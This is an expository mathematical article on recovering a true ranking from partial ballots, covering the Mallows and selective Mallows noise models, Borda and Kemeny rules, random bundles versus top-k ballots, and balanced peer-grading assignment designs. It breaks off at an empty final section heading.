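# Recovering a true ranking from partial ballots: ranked subsets, peer grading and randomised approval voting

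## The problem, the noise model and the measures of success

Rank aggregation merges many people's judgements about a set of candidates into one ranking. Voting theorists usually treat those judgements as preferences and look for a fair compromise. In some settings, however, the candidates have a correct order that nobody knows, and each ballot gives only partial, error-prone information about it. Merging the ballots then means estimating that order, and a method is better the more closely its output agrees with it.

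Suppose an exam produces 1,000 papers and there are too few teachers to mark them. Each student ranks eight other students' papers from best to worst, and each paper goes to eight students. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014) studied this scheme for massive online courses in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*. They preferred rankings to marks because students have little practice in marking on an absolute scale and may gain by giving everybody else low marks.

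The correct order of all the papers is the *ground truth*. The eight papers that one student receives are a *bundle*, and the student's ordering of them is a *partial ranking*. Let m be the number of candidates, n the number of voters and k the number of candidates that one voter ranks. In peer grading every voter also wrote one of the candidates, so m = n. In the example both are 1,000, and k = 8. A thousand papers form 499,500 pairs and a bundle of eight contains 28, so all the students together compare at most 28,000 pairs, under 6% of the total. The order of the remaining pairs has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

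On an *approval ballot*, the voter names the t candidates that seem best but does not order them. Here t lies between 1 and m−1, since a ballot that approves everybody or nobody carries no information. The usual way to merge such ballots is to sort the candidates by their number of approvals.

A simple rule for merging partial rankings comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who presented a points system to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. In the version for bundles, first place earns k points, second place k−1, and so on down to one point for last place. A candidate's *Borda score* is the sum of its points across all its bundles. In the exam, this score lies between 8 and 64. Equivalently, a paper earns one point for each bundle it is in and one more each time a grader places another paper below it.

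### What counts as success

*Exact recovery* means that the merged ranking matches the ground truth in every position, with high probability. *Approximate recovery* means that the merged ranking orders a high share of the pairs correctly. Equivalently, its *Kendall tau distance* from the ground truth, which is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, is small compared with the maximum of m(m−1)/2 for m items.

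The exam can recover the true ranking only approximately. If two papers are adjacent in the ground truth and never share a bundle, swapping them leaves every correct partial ranking unchanged, so no merging rule can determine which is better. With k = 8, a paper is compared with at most 56 of the other 999, so there will be many such pairs. This probably does little harm to grading, because two adjacent papers would mostly get the same mark anyway. A random ranking orders half the pairs correctly on average, so the baseline for the percentage of correctly ordered pairs is 50%. Even at 90%, a ranking of 1,000 papers has 49,950 pairs in the wrong order.

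Where exact recovery is possible, the natural measure of a rule is the number of votes it needs. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, define the accuracy of a rule with n votes as the lowest probability, over all possible ground truths, that it returns the ground truth. The *sample complexity* for an error level ε is the smallest n at which this accuracy reaches 1−ε. Depending on the rule, it can grow anywhere from logarithmically to exponentially in m.

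### Condorcet's process and the Mallows model

Calculating any of these quantities requires a model of how voters make mistakes. The oldest is due to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published an essay on majority decisions and probability in 1785. In his model, a voter compares every pair of candidates and picks the better one with probability q, which is greater than one half and the same for every pair. Each decision is independent of the others. If the decisions form a ranking, that ranking is the vote. If they contain a cycle (a above b, b above c, c above a), the voter discards them all and starts again.

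A short calculation gives the probability of each possible vote. There are M = m(m−1)/2 pairs. One round of the process produces a particular ranking that reverses r of them with probability

q^(M−r) · (1−q)^r = q^M · φ^r, where φ = (1−q)/q.

All rankings share the factor q^M, and starting again after a cycle only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The probability of a ranking is therefore φ^r / Z, where r is its Kendall tau distance from the ground truth and Z is a constant. The statistician Colin Mallows rediscovered this distribution in 1957, and it is now called the *Mallows model*. At φ = 0 every voter reports the ground truth, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely.

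With three candidates whose true order is a, b, c, and with q = 0.75, the noise parameter φ is 1/3. The six possible votes then have these probabilities:

| Vote | Pairs reversed | Probability in one round | Probability after restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 0 | 27/64 | 0.519 |
| a c b | 1 | 9/64 | 0.173 |
| b a c | 1 | 9/64 | 0.173 |
| b c a | 2 | 3/64 | 0.058 |
| c a b | 2 | 3/64 | 0.058 |
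| c b a | 3 | 1/64 | 0.019 |

The missing 12/64 is the probability of the two cycles. A voter who is right on three pairs out of four therefore orders three candidates correctly only about half the time.

The restarts also make the final vote more accurate on a and c. It ranks a above b with probability 39/52, which is exactly q, but a above c with probability 45/52, or 0.865. In the more common of the two cycles, the voter's only mistake is to put c above a, so discarding cycles removes more wrong decisions on that pair than right ones. The parameter q is the accuracy of a single decision, but in the finished ranking it is the accuracy only for pairs of candidates that are neighbours in the ground truth.

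The process is too slow for simulating anything but small sets. At q = 0.75, about one round in 220 succeeds with eight candidates and about one in 2.4 million with twelve. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris simulated their graders this way and had to leave out the results for bundles of twelve at the higher noise levels because the generator never finished.

Repeated insertion, a faster method described by Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, builds the vote by adding candidates one at a time in their true order, so each new candidate is worse than everyone already in the list. Its most likely position is last, and the probability is multiplied by φ for each better candidate it is placed above. Each of these placements reverses one pair, so the finished ranking again has probability proportional to φ^r. The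 construction also gives the constant Z as the product (1+φ)(1+φ+φ²)…(1+φ+…+φ^(m−1)). For three candidates at φ = 1/3, Z equals 52/27, which agrees with the table.

### The most likely ranking

Given a noise model, a *maximum likelihood rule* returns the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) explains the idea with two candidates. A hundred people choose between a and b, each is right 60% of the time, and a wins by 55 to 45. If a is better, 55 people were right and 45 were wrong, and if b is better, it was the other way round. The votes are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as probable in the first case as in the second, so the rule picks a. With two candidates, the maximum likelihood rule is majority vote.

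With three or more candidates, the majorities can contradict each other. In an example that Young takes from Condorcet, 33 of 60 voters put a above b and 27 put b above a, while 42 prefer b to c and 35 prefer c to a. The most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual pairwise votes. Of the six possible rankings, b > c > a agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes, a > b > c with 100, and the other four with 94 or fewer. Each additional vote in agreement multiplies the likelihood by q/(1−q), so b > c > a is the most likely ranking for any q above one half, and at q = 0.75 it is 81 times as likely as a > b > c. In effect, the rule reverses the narrowest of the three majorities, the one for a over b.

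The same reasoning covers any number of candidates. Under Mallows noise, the probability of a set of full rankings is a product of terms φ^r / Z, and Z does not depend on which ranking is the true one. The most likely ground truth is therefore the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the votes. The *Kemeny rule* selects this ranking. Computing it is NP-hard in general, which is one reason researchers study simpler rules such as Borda's.

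Condorcet solved the case of three candidates but, on Young's reading, got confused when there were more. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, still credited him with a novel and statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. Young also pointed out that, contrary to Condorcet's claim, a candidate who beats every other by a majority is not always the one most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best candidate. A rule that is optimal for finding the most likely ranking may therefore not be optimal for finding the most likely winner.

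One can fairly object that there is no ground truth in politics, where values differ. The objection is much weaker for a jury, or for a board whose members agree on the aim but disagree about the means, and Young uses these cases to defend Condorcet. The rule may still be useful to someone who rejects the premise that a ground truth exists, because Young (1990), in *Condorcet's theory of voting*, also derives it from axioms. It is the only rule that satisfies several standard conditions and a variant of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (roughly, that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third).

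Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, started from common voting rules and asked which are maximum likelihood rules for some noise model. They required votes to be independent given the correct outcome, because otherwise every rule qualifies. Only some rules meet this condition, and the list for rules that return a single winner differs from the list for rules that return a ranking. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah proved that under Mallows noise no rule needs fewer votes to recover the true ranking than Kemeny's with random tie-breaking, but they also constructed a noise model in which another rule needs fewer votes than the maximum likelihood rule.

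### Two models of a partial ballot

The Mallows model describes a vote on all m candidates. A student who ranks eight papers, or a citizen who approves three projects, casts a smaller ballot. The model can be extended to such ballots in two ways, which give very different predictions for the same φ.

In the first, the voter privately forms a complete noisy ranking and reports part of it. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, model an approval ballot as the top t candidates of a full Mallows ranking. They also describe a variant that never builds the ranking. The voter still decides every pair, but starts again only if there is no set of t candidates each of which beats everyone outside it. Both procedures produce the same ballots with the same probabilities, because the chance of avoiding cycles inside the chosen set and inside the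 remainder depends only on the sizes of the two groups. The stricter test, which requires a full ranking, therefore rejects every possible ballot at the same rate.

Statisticians often assume that each incomplete ranking comes from a hidden full ranking. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, use the term "coarsening" for a random process that removes some of the positions from a full ranking. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) makes the same assumption about lists of favourites and rankings with gaps.

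In the second model, the noise acts only on the candidates that the voter sees. The student runs Condorcet's process on the eight papers in the bundle, and the other 992 don't affect the result. The simulations of Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris use this model. In *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020) generalised it to bundles of any size and named it the *selective Mallows model*. They parameterise the noise by β, where φ = e^(−β).

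The two models differ in how they treat distance. Consider two candidates that are d places apart in the ground truth. In a full Mallows ranking they come out in the right order with probability

(d+1)/(1−φ^(d+1)) − d/(1−φ^d),

a result that Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, credit to Mallows. The ratio of sums in *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) gives the same values. The total number of candidates does not appear in the formula, only the gap d.

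Repeated insertion shows where it comes from. Only the d+1 candidates from the better one to the worse one matter. Write S_j for the sum 1+φ+…+φ^(j−1). When all of them except the worst are in the list, the best stands at position i with probability φ^(i−1)/S_d. The worst then enters somewhere ahead of it with probability φ^(d+1−i)·S_i/S_(d+1). Multiply the two and add over i from 1 to d, and the chance of a reversal is

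φ^d · (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_d) / (S_d · S_(d+1)).

The leading factor φ^d makes mistakes on distant pairs exponentially rare. In the selective model the gap that counts is the one within the bundle. Two candidates shown on their own are always neighbours there, and the voter reverses them with probability φ/(1+φ) = 1−q, however far apart they are in truth. At φ = 1/3 the figures are as follows:

| Places apart in the ground truth | Reversed in a full ranking | Reversed when only these two are shown |
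|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25% |

The gap between the models is even larger for the exam. At φ = 1/3, a student who applies the noise directly to a bundle of eight papers reverses about 3 of the 28 pairs on average and ranks the whole bundle correctly 7% of the time. A student who first ranked all 1,000 papers with the same φ would reverse about 499 of the 499,500 pairs. Eight papers picked at random from that ranking would contain 0.03 reversed pairs on average, so at least 97% of such bundles would have no mistakes. A value of φ therefore means little without its model, and a theorem proved under one model does not carry over to the other just because both use the same symbol.

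The choice of model also affects the calculation used to merge ballots. In the selective model, the likelihood of a bundle depends only on its size, φ and the number of pairs inside it that the voter reversed. The most likely ground truth is therefore again the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements within bundles. With a hidden full ranking, the probability of a ballot is a sum over all the complete rankings that could have produced it.

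Neither model is a fully convincing description of people. A student who has read eight papers has no private ranking of a thousand, which favours the selective model. Yet under that model, a grader who sees only the best and the worst paper of the year confuses them as often as two papers of nearly equal merit, which is hard to believe. The full-ranking model has the opposite fault because, as Boehmer and colleagues point out, the share of reversed pairs in a full Mallows ranking shrinks towards zero as m grows, for a fixed φ below 1. They compared this with three collections of real rankings: weekly media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts, and the stages of the Tour de France. In all three, the level of disagreement stayed roughly constant as the number of candidates changed. The Spotify charts with 50 to 60 songs correspond to a φ of about 0.6, and those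 with 160 songs to about 0.8. None of these rankings came from voters who saw a small bundle, so they do not decide between the two models, but they are a reason to distrust any forecast that applies a φ measured on a short list to a long one.

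## Asking for a random subset or for the voter's top choices

If a voter can rank only k of the m candidates, the organisers can either assign each voter a random subset of k candidates to rank or ask for the voter's k favourites in order, which gives a *top-k ballot*. Bentert and Skowron (2020) compared the two in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*.

They assumed that every voter has a complete ranking in mind and truthfully reports part of it, but they did not assume a ground truth. The aim is to reproduce the outcome that the complete rankings would have given. They measured success by the *approximation ratio*, which is the selected candidate's full-ballot score divided by that of the full-ballot winner. A ratio of 1 does not mean that the method found the truly best candidate, because the full-ballot winner may not be the best.

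### What random bundles can estimate

A *positional scoring rule* awards a fixed number of points for each position on a complete ballot. Borda's rule can award m−j points for position j, one fewer than in the earlier convention, and the resulting order is the same. *Plurality* awards one point for first place and none for any other position.

With random bundles, Bentert and Skowron give α_i points to the candidate that comes i-th in a bundle. They divide each candidate's total by the number of voters who ranked it, since some candidates turn up more often than others, and multiply by n. If a voter has a candidate at position j of the complete ranking, and the candidate is in that voter's bundle, it receives on average

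λ(j) = Σ α_i · C(j−1, i−1) · C(m−j, k−i) / C(m−1, k−1)

points, where the sum runs over i from 1 to k and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The formula follows from counting. The other k−1 members of the bundle are equally likely to be any of the C(m−1, k−1) subsets of the remaining candidates. The candidate comes i-th exactly when i−1 of them are from the j−1 candidates above it and k−i are from the m−j below it, which is true of C(j−1, i−1)·C(m−j, k−i) subsets. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all draws of the bundles equals the score that λ would give on complete ballots.

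For k = 2, with one point for the better candidate of the pair, only the term i = 1 remains and λ(j) = (m−j)/(m−1), which is the Borda score divided by a constant. A candidate's chance of beating a random opponent is proportional to the number of candidates below it, so pairs are enough for Borda. Larger bundles with Borda points also work, because each candidate ranked below a given one appears with it in the bundle with the same probability, (k−1)/(m−1).

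Other rules need larger bundles. Each term of λ is a polynomial in j of degree k−1, and varying the α_i produces every polynomial of degree k−1 or less. Pairs give straight lines, which correspond to Borda, and triples add parabolas. Plurality's points are zero at m−1 positions and nonzero at the other, so they need a polynomial of degree m−1 and hence k = m, the complete ballot. Approving a fixed number of candidates also requires the complete ballot. With four candidates, triples can estimate a rule with points s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ only if s₁ − 3s₂ + 3s₃ − s₄ = 0. Borda's 3, 2, 1, 0 satisfies this, but the left side is 1 for plurality's 1, 0, 0, 0 and −2 for approval of two candidates, with points 1, 1, 0, 0.

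Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) proved in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* that no procedure can compute any scoring rules from the same bundles except those in Bentert and Skowron's family. This holds even if the organiser knows exactly what share of the electorate holds each possible ordering of any k candidates. For any other scoring rule, there are electorates in which no method finds the winner with probability above 1/m, which is no better than a blind guess.

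An example with three candidates shows why plurality fails. In one electorate, half the voters rank a > b > c and half rank c > b > a. In another, half rank b > a > c and half rank c > a > b. Every pair ties in both electorates, so questions about pairs cannot distinguish them, but b has no first places in the first electorate and half of them in the second. The general proof keeps a and b next to each other on every ballot and sets their order by whether the number of candidates above them is even or odd. An organiser who leaves even one candidate out of the question cannot tell whether that number is even or odd. Halpern and colleagues use the same idea to show that the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, also fails.

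If a rule can't be estimated from bundles, a close substitute may be good enough. The harmonic rule gives 1/j points for position j. For 50 candidates, Bentert and Skowron looked for the nearest rule that can be estimated from bundles. Its points differed from the harmonic rule's by at most 0.15 at any position with k = 5, 0.03 with k = 10 and 0.0003 with k = 20.

### How many voters the estimate needs

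An unbiased estimate can still be far off when few voters contribute to it. Let s be a candidate's full-ballot score under λ. Bentert and Skowron bound the probability that the estimate misses s by a fraction ε or more by

2 · exp(−ε²ks / (6mα₁)).

They leave the proof to the full version of the paper, *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019), but the bound also follows from a short argument. Let N be the number of voters who rank the candidate. Each of them contributes between 0 and α₁ points, with mean s/n. For a fixed N, the standard Chernoff bound puts the probability of a miss at no more than 2·exp(−cN), where c = ε²s/(3nα₁). (These N voters are a sample without replacement from the electorate, which can only make the bound safer.) Since each voter ranks the candidate with probability k/m, N is binomial, and the average of exp(−cN) is

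(1 − (k/m)(1 − e^(−c)))^n ≤ exp(−n(k/m)(1 − e^(−c))).

For ε up to 1, c is at most 1/3, so 1 − e^(−c) is at least c/2. Substituting c/2 for that term gives exp(−nkc/(2m)), the exponential in the stated bound.

Bentert and Skowron illustrate the bound with 21 candidates and k = 2. The Borda winner has at least half the maximum score, so the bound becomes 2·exp(−ε²n/126). For the bound to guarantee an error within 1% with probability 0.999, there must be about 9.6 million voters; for 10%, about 96,000. Bentert and Skowron conclude from it that about 72,000 are enough for 1%, which does not follow. One gets 72,000 by counting in ordinary Borda points (s = 10n, α₁ = 20) and leaving out both the factor 6α₁ and the leading 2.

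The bound overestimates the number of voters needed, but 72,000 is still too few. With 72,000 voters, each candidate takes part in about 6,900 comparisons. If a candidate wins half of them, the standard error is 1.2% of its score, and the estimate is off by more than 1% about two times in five. By the same normal approximation, keeping the error within 1% takes about 1.1 million voters, and keeping it within 10% takes about 11,000.

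With Borda points, the number of voters the bound requires falls in proportion to 1/k. But for the exam of 1,000 papers, with m = n = 1,000 and k = 8, the bound for an average paper is above one even for a 100% error, so it guarantees nothing. Eight graders are too few to determine a paper's score accurately, so any guarantee for peer grading has to concern something weaker, such as the share of pairs ranked in the right order.

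The *Minimax rule* needs still more voters. It scores each candidate by the smallest number of voters who prefer it to any one rival, and selects the candidate with the highest score. Comparing two candidates requires ballots that contain both, and a given pair shares a bundle with probability k(k−1)/(m(m−1)), or roughly k²/m². Suppose 1,000 voters each compare two of 50 candidates. Each candidate then appears on 40 ballots on average, all of which count towards its Borda score, but a given pair appears together on only 0.8. With k = 8, the pair appears on 23. Bentert and Skowron's bound for Minimax has k²/m² in the exponent where the Borda bound has k/m. A safe version would use the exact probability, which for k = 2 is only about half of k²/m².

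Halpern and colleagues proved that a deterministic method that always finds the Borda winner must, in the worst case, ask about enough bundles to cover every pair of candidates, however carefully it chooses the bundles. With 1,000 candidates and k = 8, this takes at least 17,840 different bundles, even if each question revealed the views of the whole electorate. Finding a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every other by a majority, takes far fewer questions. A knockout tournament leaves one possible winner, and the organiser then compares that candidate with everyone they have not yet faced. The two stages together take fewer than 2m pairwise questions.

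### What lists of favourites can guarantee

However many people submit top-k ballots, the organiser learns nothing about how each voter would order the candidates they left out, and so has to allow for the worst possible order.

Under Borda's rule with m = 20 and k = 5, each ballot shows 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 + 15 = 85 points, an average of 4.25 per candidate. Suppose all 20 candidates tie at 4.25 visible points per voter and the organiser selects a. Every voter who left a out might have ranked it last, in which case its full-ballot score is also 4.25. A rival b might have earned its 4.25 points by coming first on 22% of the ballots, and might be sixth on all the others, where it would get 14 points. The full-ballot score of b would then be 15.1 per voter, so a would have only 28% of the winner's score.

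For a general scoring rule, write p_j for the points at position j and P for the sum of the first k. Bentert and Skowron's guarantee is

P / (m·p_(k+1) + (1 − p_(k+1)/p₁)·P),

which in the example is 85/302.4, or 0.281. To achieve it, their algorithm calculates the lowest and the highest score that each candidate could have, given the ballots. It selects either the candidate with the best lowest score or the one with the best highest score, depending on which choice has the better guaranteed ratio.

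This caution can lead the algorithm to select a candidate who cannot win. In one of the paper's examples, a rule gives 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points to five candidates, and four voters submit the top-2 ballots B > A, C > A, D > A and E > A. The algorithm selects A because A is certain to have four points, while each of the others is certain of only three. But the four voters have only four last places to assign, so at least two of the others must finish with five points or more, and A cannot win.

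Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) independently derived the same ratio in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, where they write it as its inverse, 3.56. They also showed that a much simpler method achieves it by giving listed candidates their usual points and unlisted ones zero. The guarantee varies widely between rules. For the same m and k, the harmonic rule has a ratio of about 0.44, because it awards few points for positions the ballot does not show. For Minimax, no method can guarantee more than 1/15. Copeland's rule, which counts the rivals a candidate beats by a majority, has no positive guarantee under the natural top-k version, since the candidate it selects may lose every contest on complete ballots.

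### How the two ballots perform in simulations

Worst cases may be rare, so Bentert and Skowron also simulated elections with 50 candidates and between 10 and 1,000 voters, each of whom ranked two, five or eight candidates. They ran 500 elections for every combination and used three kinds of electorate. In the *impartial culture*, every ranking is equally likely. In the one-dimensional model, voters and candidates have random positions on a line, and each voter prefers nearer candidates. The third mixes three Mallows models, each with its own random central ranking and its own φ.

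For Borda's rule, random bundles did much better than top-k ballots in the one-dimensional and Mallows electorates. With more than a couple of hundred voters, one random pair per voter was usually enough for a high ratio. Top-k ballots probably did poorly in one dimension because a voter's nearest two or five candidates show who is close to that voter but not who is central, and Borda's rule favours central candidates.

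Top-k ballots did better than random subsets in the impartial culture, but there candidates differ in popularity only by chance, so it matters little which one is elected. A rough calculation shows that with 1,000 voters, even a candidate picked at random would have about 96% of the winner's Borda score.

The results for Minimax were less favourable to random bundles. Top-k ballots usually did better, although they did much worse in the one-dimensional model. Random bundles gave good results in every electorate only with k = 8 and around 1,000 voters. This is to be expected, since any given pair of candidates seldom appears in the same bundle.

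Ayadi and colleagues tested top-k ballots alone and asked how often they select the same winner as complete ballots. They drew 1,000 elections for each setting from a single Mallows model with seven candidates. For Borda's rule, with the average of the remaining points for each unlisted candidate, the shares of matching winners were as follows:

| φ | 100 voters, k = 1 | 100 voters, k = 2 | 500 voters, k = 1 | 500 voters, k = 2 |
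|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| 1 | 43% | 58% | 40% | 58% |

These electorates suit top-k ballots because all the voters' rankings vary around one central ranking, so many voters put its best candidate first. With 20 candidates, 2,000 voters and φ = 0.9, eight names per ballot were enough to find the Borda winner. Winners were harder to predict with real voters. Ayadi and colleagues drew samples from the 3,662 ballots of the 2002 election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates. With 50 voters and three names per ballot, most rules picked the same winner as they would from full ballots about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the single transferable vote and 92% for the harmonic rule.

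All these figures measure agreement with complete ballots, although Ayadi and colleagues call the full-ballot winner the "true winner". At φ = 1 there is no true ranking, so the 58% in the table is how often short ballots reproduce a winner decided by chance. When φ is below 1, swapping a better candidate with a worse one ranked below it always makes a Mallows ranking less probable. The expected Borda scores are therefore in the true order, and with enough voters the full-ballot winner is the best candidate. With 100 voters at φ = 0.9 it may not be, and if short ballots produce a different winner, that does not show which of the two is wrong. Finding the best candidate is also much less than recovering the whole order, since lists of favourites contain little information about the lowest-ranked candidates. The error bounds for random bundles assume that each voter has a complete ranking.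 Under the selective Mallows model, the noise acts only on the bundle, so there are no complete ballots to approximate.

### Ballots that voters cut short

Many voters leave candidates out without being told to. In the main data set of *An autocomplete model for elections* (2026), only about 11.6% of the ballots were complete. The paper proposes a random-walk model that can extend partial ballots so that analysts can apply rules that require complete ones. Partial ballots like these differ from the top-k ballots in the theorems because the voter decides where to stop, and that decision may depend on what the voter thinks of the remaining candidates.

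How a rule scores unlisted candidates also affects how people vote. Ayadi and colleagues found that giving these candidates zero points or average points produced very similar results under Borda's rule, but their voters were honest. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) considers committee elections with rules based on Borda scores. If unlisted candidates receive generous points, a voter can hurt disliked candidates by dishonestly placing them low on a longer ballot, where they get fewer points than if left off. A voter who must rank a random bundle in full cannot leave anyone out, but can still rank a strong rival last.

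Organisers can also save effort by asking fewer people for complete ballots. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, studied how many randomly chosen voters must submit full approval ballots for organisers to find a committee that represents the electorate proportionally. Ignoring smaller factors, about c⁴·log(m/δ) ballots are enough to choose c members from m candidates with a failure probability of at most δ, and some electorates require on the order of c³. This upper bound grows only logarithmically with m, whereas methods that ask each voter about a few candidates need a number of voters at least proportional to m.

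Borda scores allow a similar saving. In the example with 21 candidates, about 11,000 voters had to compare one random pair each to bring the error below 10%. If a candidate's positions are spread evenly over the ballots, a random sample of about 400 complete rankings would achieve the same accuracy, but each voter would have to rank all 21 candidates.

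## Sharing out the candidates among the voters

In peer grading, the organisers decide who ranks what. They usually choose a balanced design, in which every student ranks k papers, every paper goes to k students, and nobody gets their own. This spreads the work fairly and makes Borda scores comparable, since every paper is ranked the same number of times.

The *bundle graph* of such an assignment has a node for each paper on one side, a node for each grader on the other, and an edge wherever a paper is in a grader's bundle. In a balanced design every node has k edges, so the graph for the exam with 1,000 papers and k = 8 has 8,000 edges.

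### Building a random assignment

Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris build the graph in rounds in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016). They start with an edge between every grader and every paper except the grader's own. In each round they draw a random *perfect matching* from the remaining edges, which gives each grader one paper and each paper one grader. They then delete those edges so that nobody gets the same paper twice. After k rounds, every grader has a full bundle of k papers.

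This procedure never gets stuck. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that a perfect matching exists if and only if every set of s papers has at least s eligible graders in total. If every paper and every grader has d edges left, a set of s papers has sd edges. Each grader has at most d of these, so the edges reach at least s graders. Since d starts at m−1 and falls by one in each round, the method works for any k up to m−1.

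Hall's theorem guarantees that a matching exists, but a careless search can still miss it. In their 2014 simulations, Caragiannis and colleagues took the papers one at a time, picked a random free grader for each, and started again if a paper had none left. In the exam, about 4% of attempts would fail this way. In round j, the last paper has j forbidden graders, and the only grader still free is one of them with probability about j/1,000. These probabilities add up to about 36/1,000 over the eight rounds. To make all matchings equally likely, one can instead shuffle the whole list of graders until no paper gets a forbidden one. This takes about e^j shuffles in round j, or about 3,000 in the eighth.

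If the numbers of candidates and voters differ, each candidate needs r = nk/m places. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) uses a language model to rank search results in small batches. It forms the batches by joining r shuffled copies of the list end to end and cutting the result into pieces of k items. A piece that spans two copies must not contain the same item twice.

Organisers can also choose the bundles first and then assign them to graders. Each student can take any of the m−k bundles that don't contain their own paper, and each bundle can go to any of m−k students, so by Hall's theorem it is again possible to give every student a different bundle. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) applies the same idea to any graph, placing reviewers and works on its nodes at random while avoiding conflicts of interest.

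### Why small bundles cannot give certainty

As the exam example showed, even correct ballots cannot settle the order of two adjacent candidates that never share a bundle. The organisers do not know in advance which candidates are adjacent, so they can be certain of recovering the whole order only if every pair shares a bundle. A candidate is in k bundles with k−1 others in each, and so meets at most k(k−1) others. Certainty therefore requires

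k(k−1) ≥ m−1,

which makes k at least about √m. With 1,000 papers, each student would have to rank at least 33, and with 10,000 papers, 101. With k = 8, certainty is impossible for more than 57 papers.

A funding panel usually has far fewer reviewers than proposals. Oruç and Atmaca (2009), in *Asymptotically Optimal Assignments In Ordinal Evaluations of Proposals*, note that covering every pair of m proposals takes at least m(m−1)/(k(k−1)) reviewers if each reads k. When each reviewer reads half the proposals and m is large, this minimum is five, but they proved that six are necessary. If only two reviewers read a proposal, they can compare it with at most 2(m/2 − 1) = m−2 others, one too few, so each proposal needs three reviewers. That makes 3m readings, which takes six reviewers at m/2 each. Six are enough if the organisers split the proposals into four quarters and give each reviewer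 a different pair of quarters.

Oruç and Atmaca proved that at least 11 reviewers are needed if each reads a third of the proposals, and at least 18 if each reads a quarter. They found assignments with 12 and 20 reviewers. Counting how many reviewers each proposal needs raises the lower bounds to 12 and 20, so their assignments use the fewest reviewers possible.

### A design in which every pair meets exactly once

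In their 2014 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues give a construction that attains the bound k(k−1) = m−1 whenever m = p²+p+1 and k = p+1 for a prime p. It is easiest to picture as a grid. Put p² of the candidates on a p × p grid, with columns and heights numbered from 0 to p−1. Call the remaining p+1 candidates u, v₀, v₁, …, v_(p−1). The bundles are:

- each column of the grid, together with u (p bundles);
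- for each slope s and starting height i, the candidates at height i + sx (mod p) in column x, together with v_s (p² bundles);
- u and all the v_s (one bundle).

Two grid candidates in the same column meet in that column's bundle. If they are in different columns x₁ and x₂, at heights y₁ and y₂, they share a sloping line when s(x₂−x₁) = y₂−y₁ (mod p). Exactly one s solves this, because p is prime and x₂−x₁ is not a multiple of it. A grid candidate meets u in its column's bundle and v_s on the line of slope s through it, and the candidates outside the grid all meet in the last bundle. So every pair meets. The m bundles contain m·k(k−1)/2 = m(m−1)/2 meetings, which is the number of pairs, so no pair meets twice.

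With p = 7, this gives 57 papers in bundles of eight. With p = 31, it gives 993 papers in bundles of 32.

The smallest case, p = 2, has seven candidates and bundles of three. Number the candidates from 1, the best, to 7, the worst, and let candidate 1 be u. If every grader ranks correctly, the points are as follows:

| Grader | Bundle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
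| 4 | {1,2,3} | 3 | 2 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | {1,4,5} | 3 | | | 2 | 1 | | |
| 3 | {1,6,7} | 3 | | | | | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | {2,4,6} | | 3 | | 2 | | 1 | |
| 6 | {2,5,7} | | 3 | | | 2 | | 1 |
| 5 | {3,4,7} | | | 3 | 2 | | | 1 |
| 7 | {3,5,6} | | | 3 | | 2 | 1 | |
| | Borda score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The scores recover the true order exactly, and would do so for any placement of the candidates in the design. Each candidate is in three bundles and meets every other candidate once, so the candidate in true position j scores 3 + (7−j) = 10−j.

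Borda's rule is sure to return the exact order from correct ballots if all pairs of candidates meet equally often. It can fail if every pair meets but some meet more often than others. Suppose five candidates, numbered from best to worst, appear in the bundles {1,3,4}, {2,3,5}, {1,2,4}, {3,4,5} and {1,2,5}. Every pair meets and each candidate is in three bundles, but the scores are 9, 7, 7, 4 and 3. Candidates 2 and 3 tie, although a grader compared them and put 2 first, because candidate 2 has harder opponents. It meets the best candidate twice, while candidate 3 does so only once.

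### Large designs and repeated pairs

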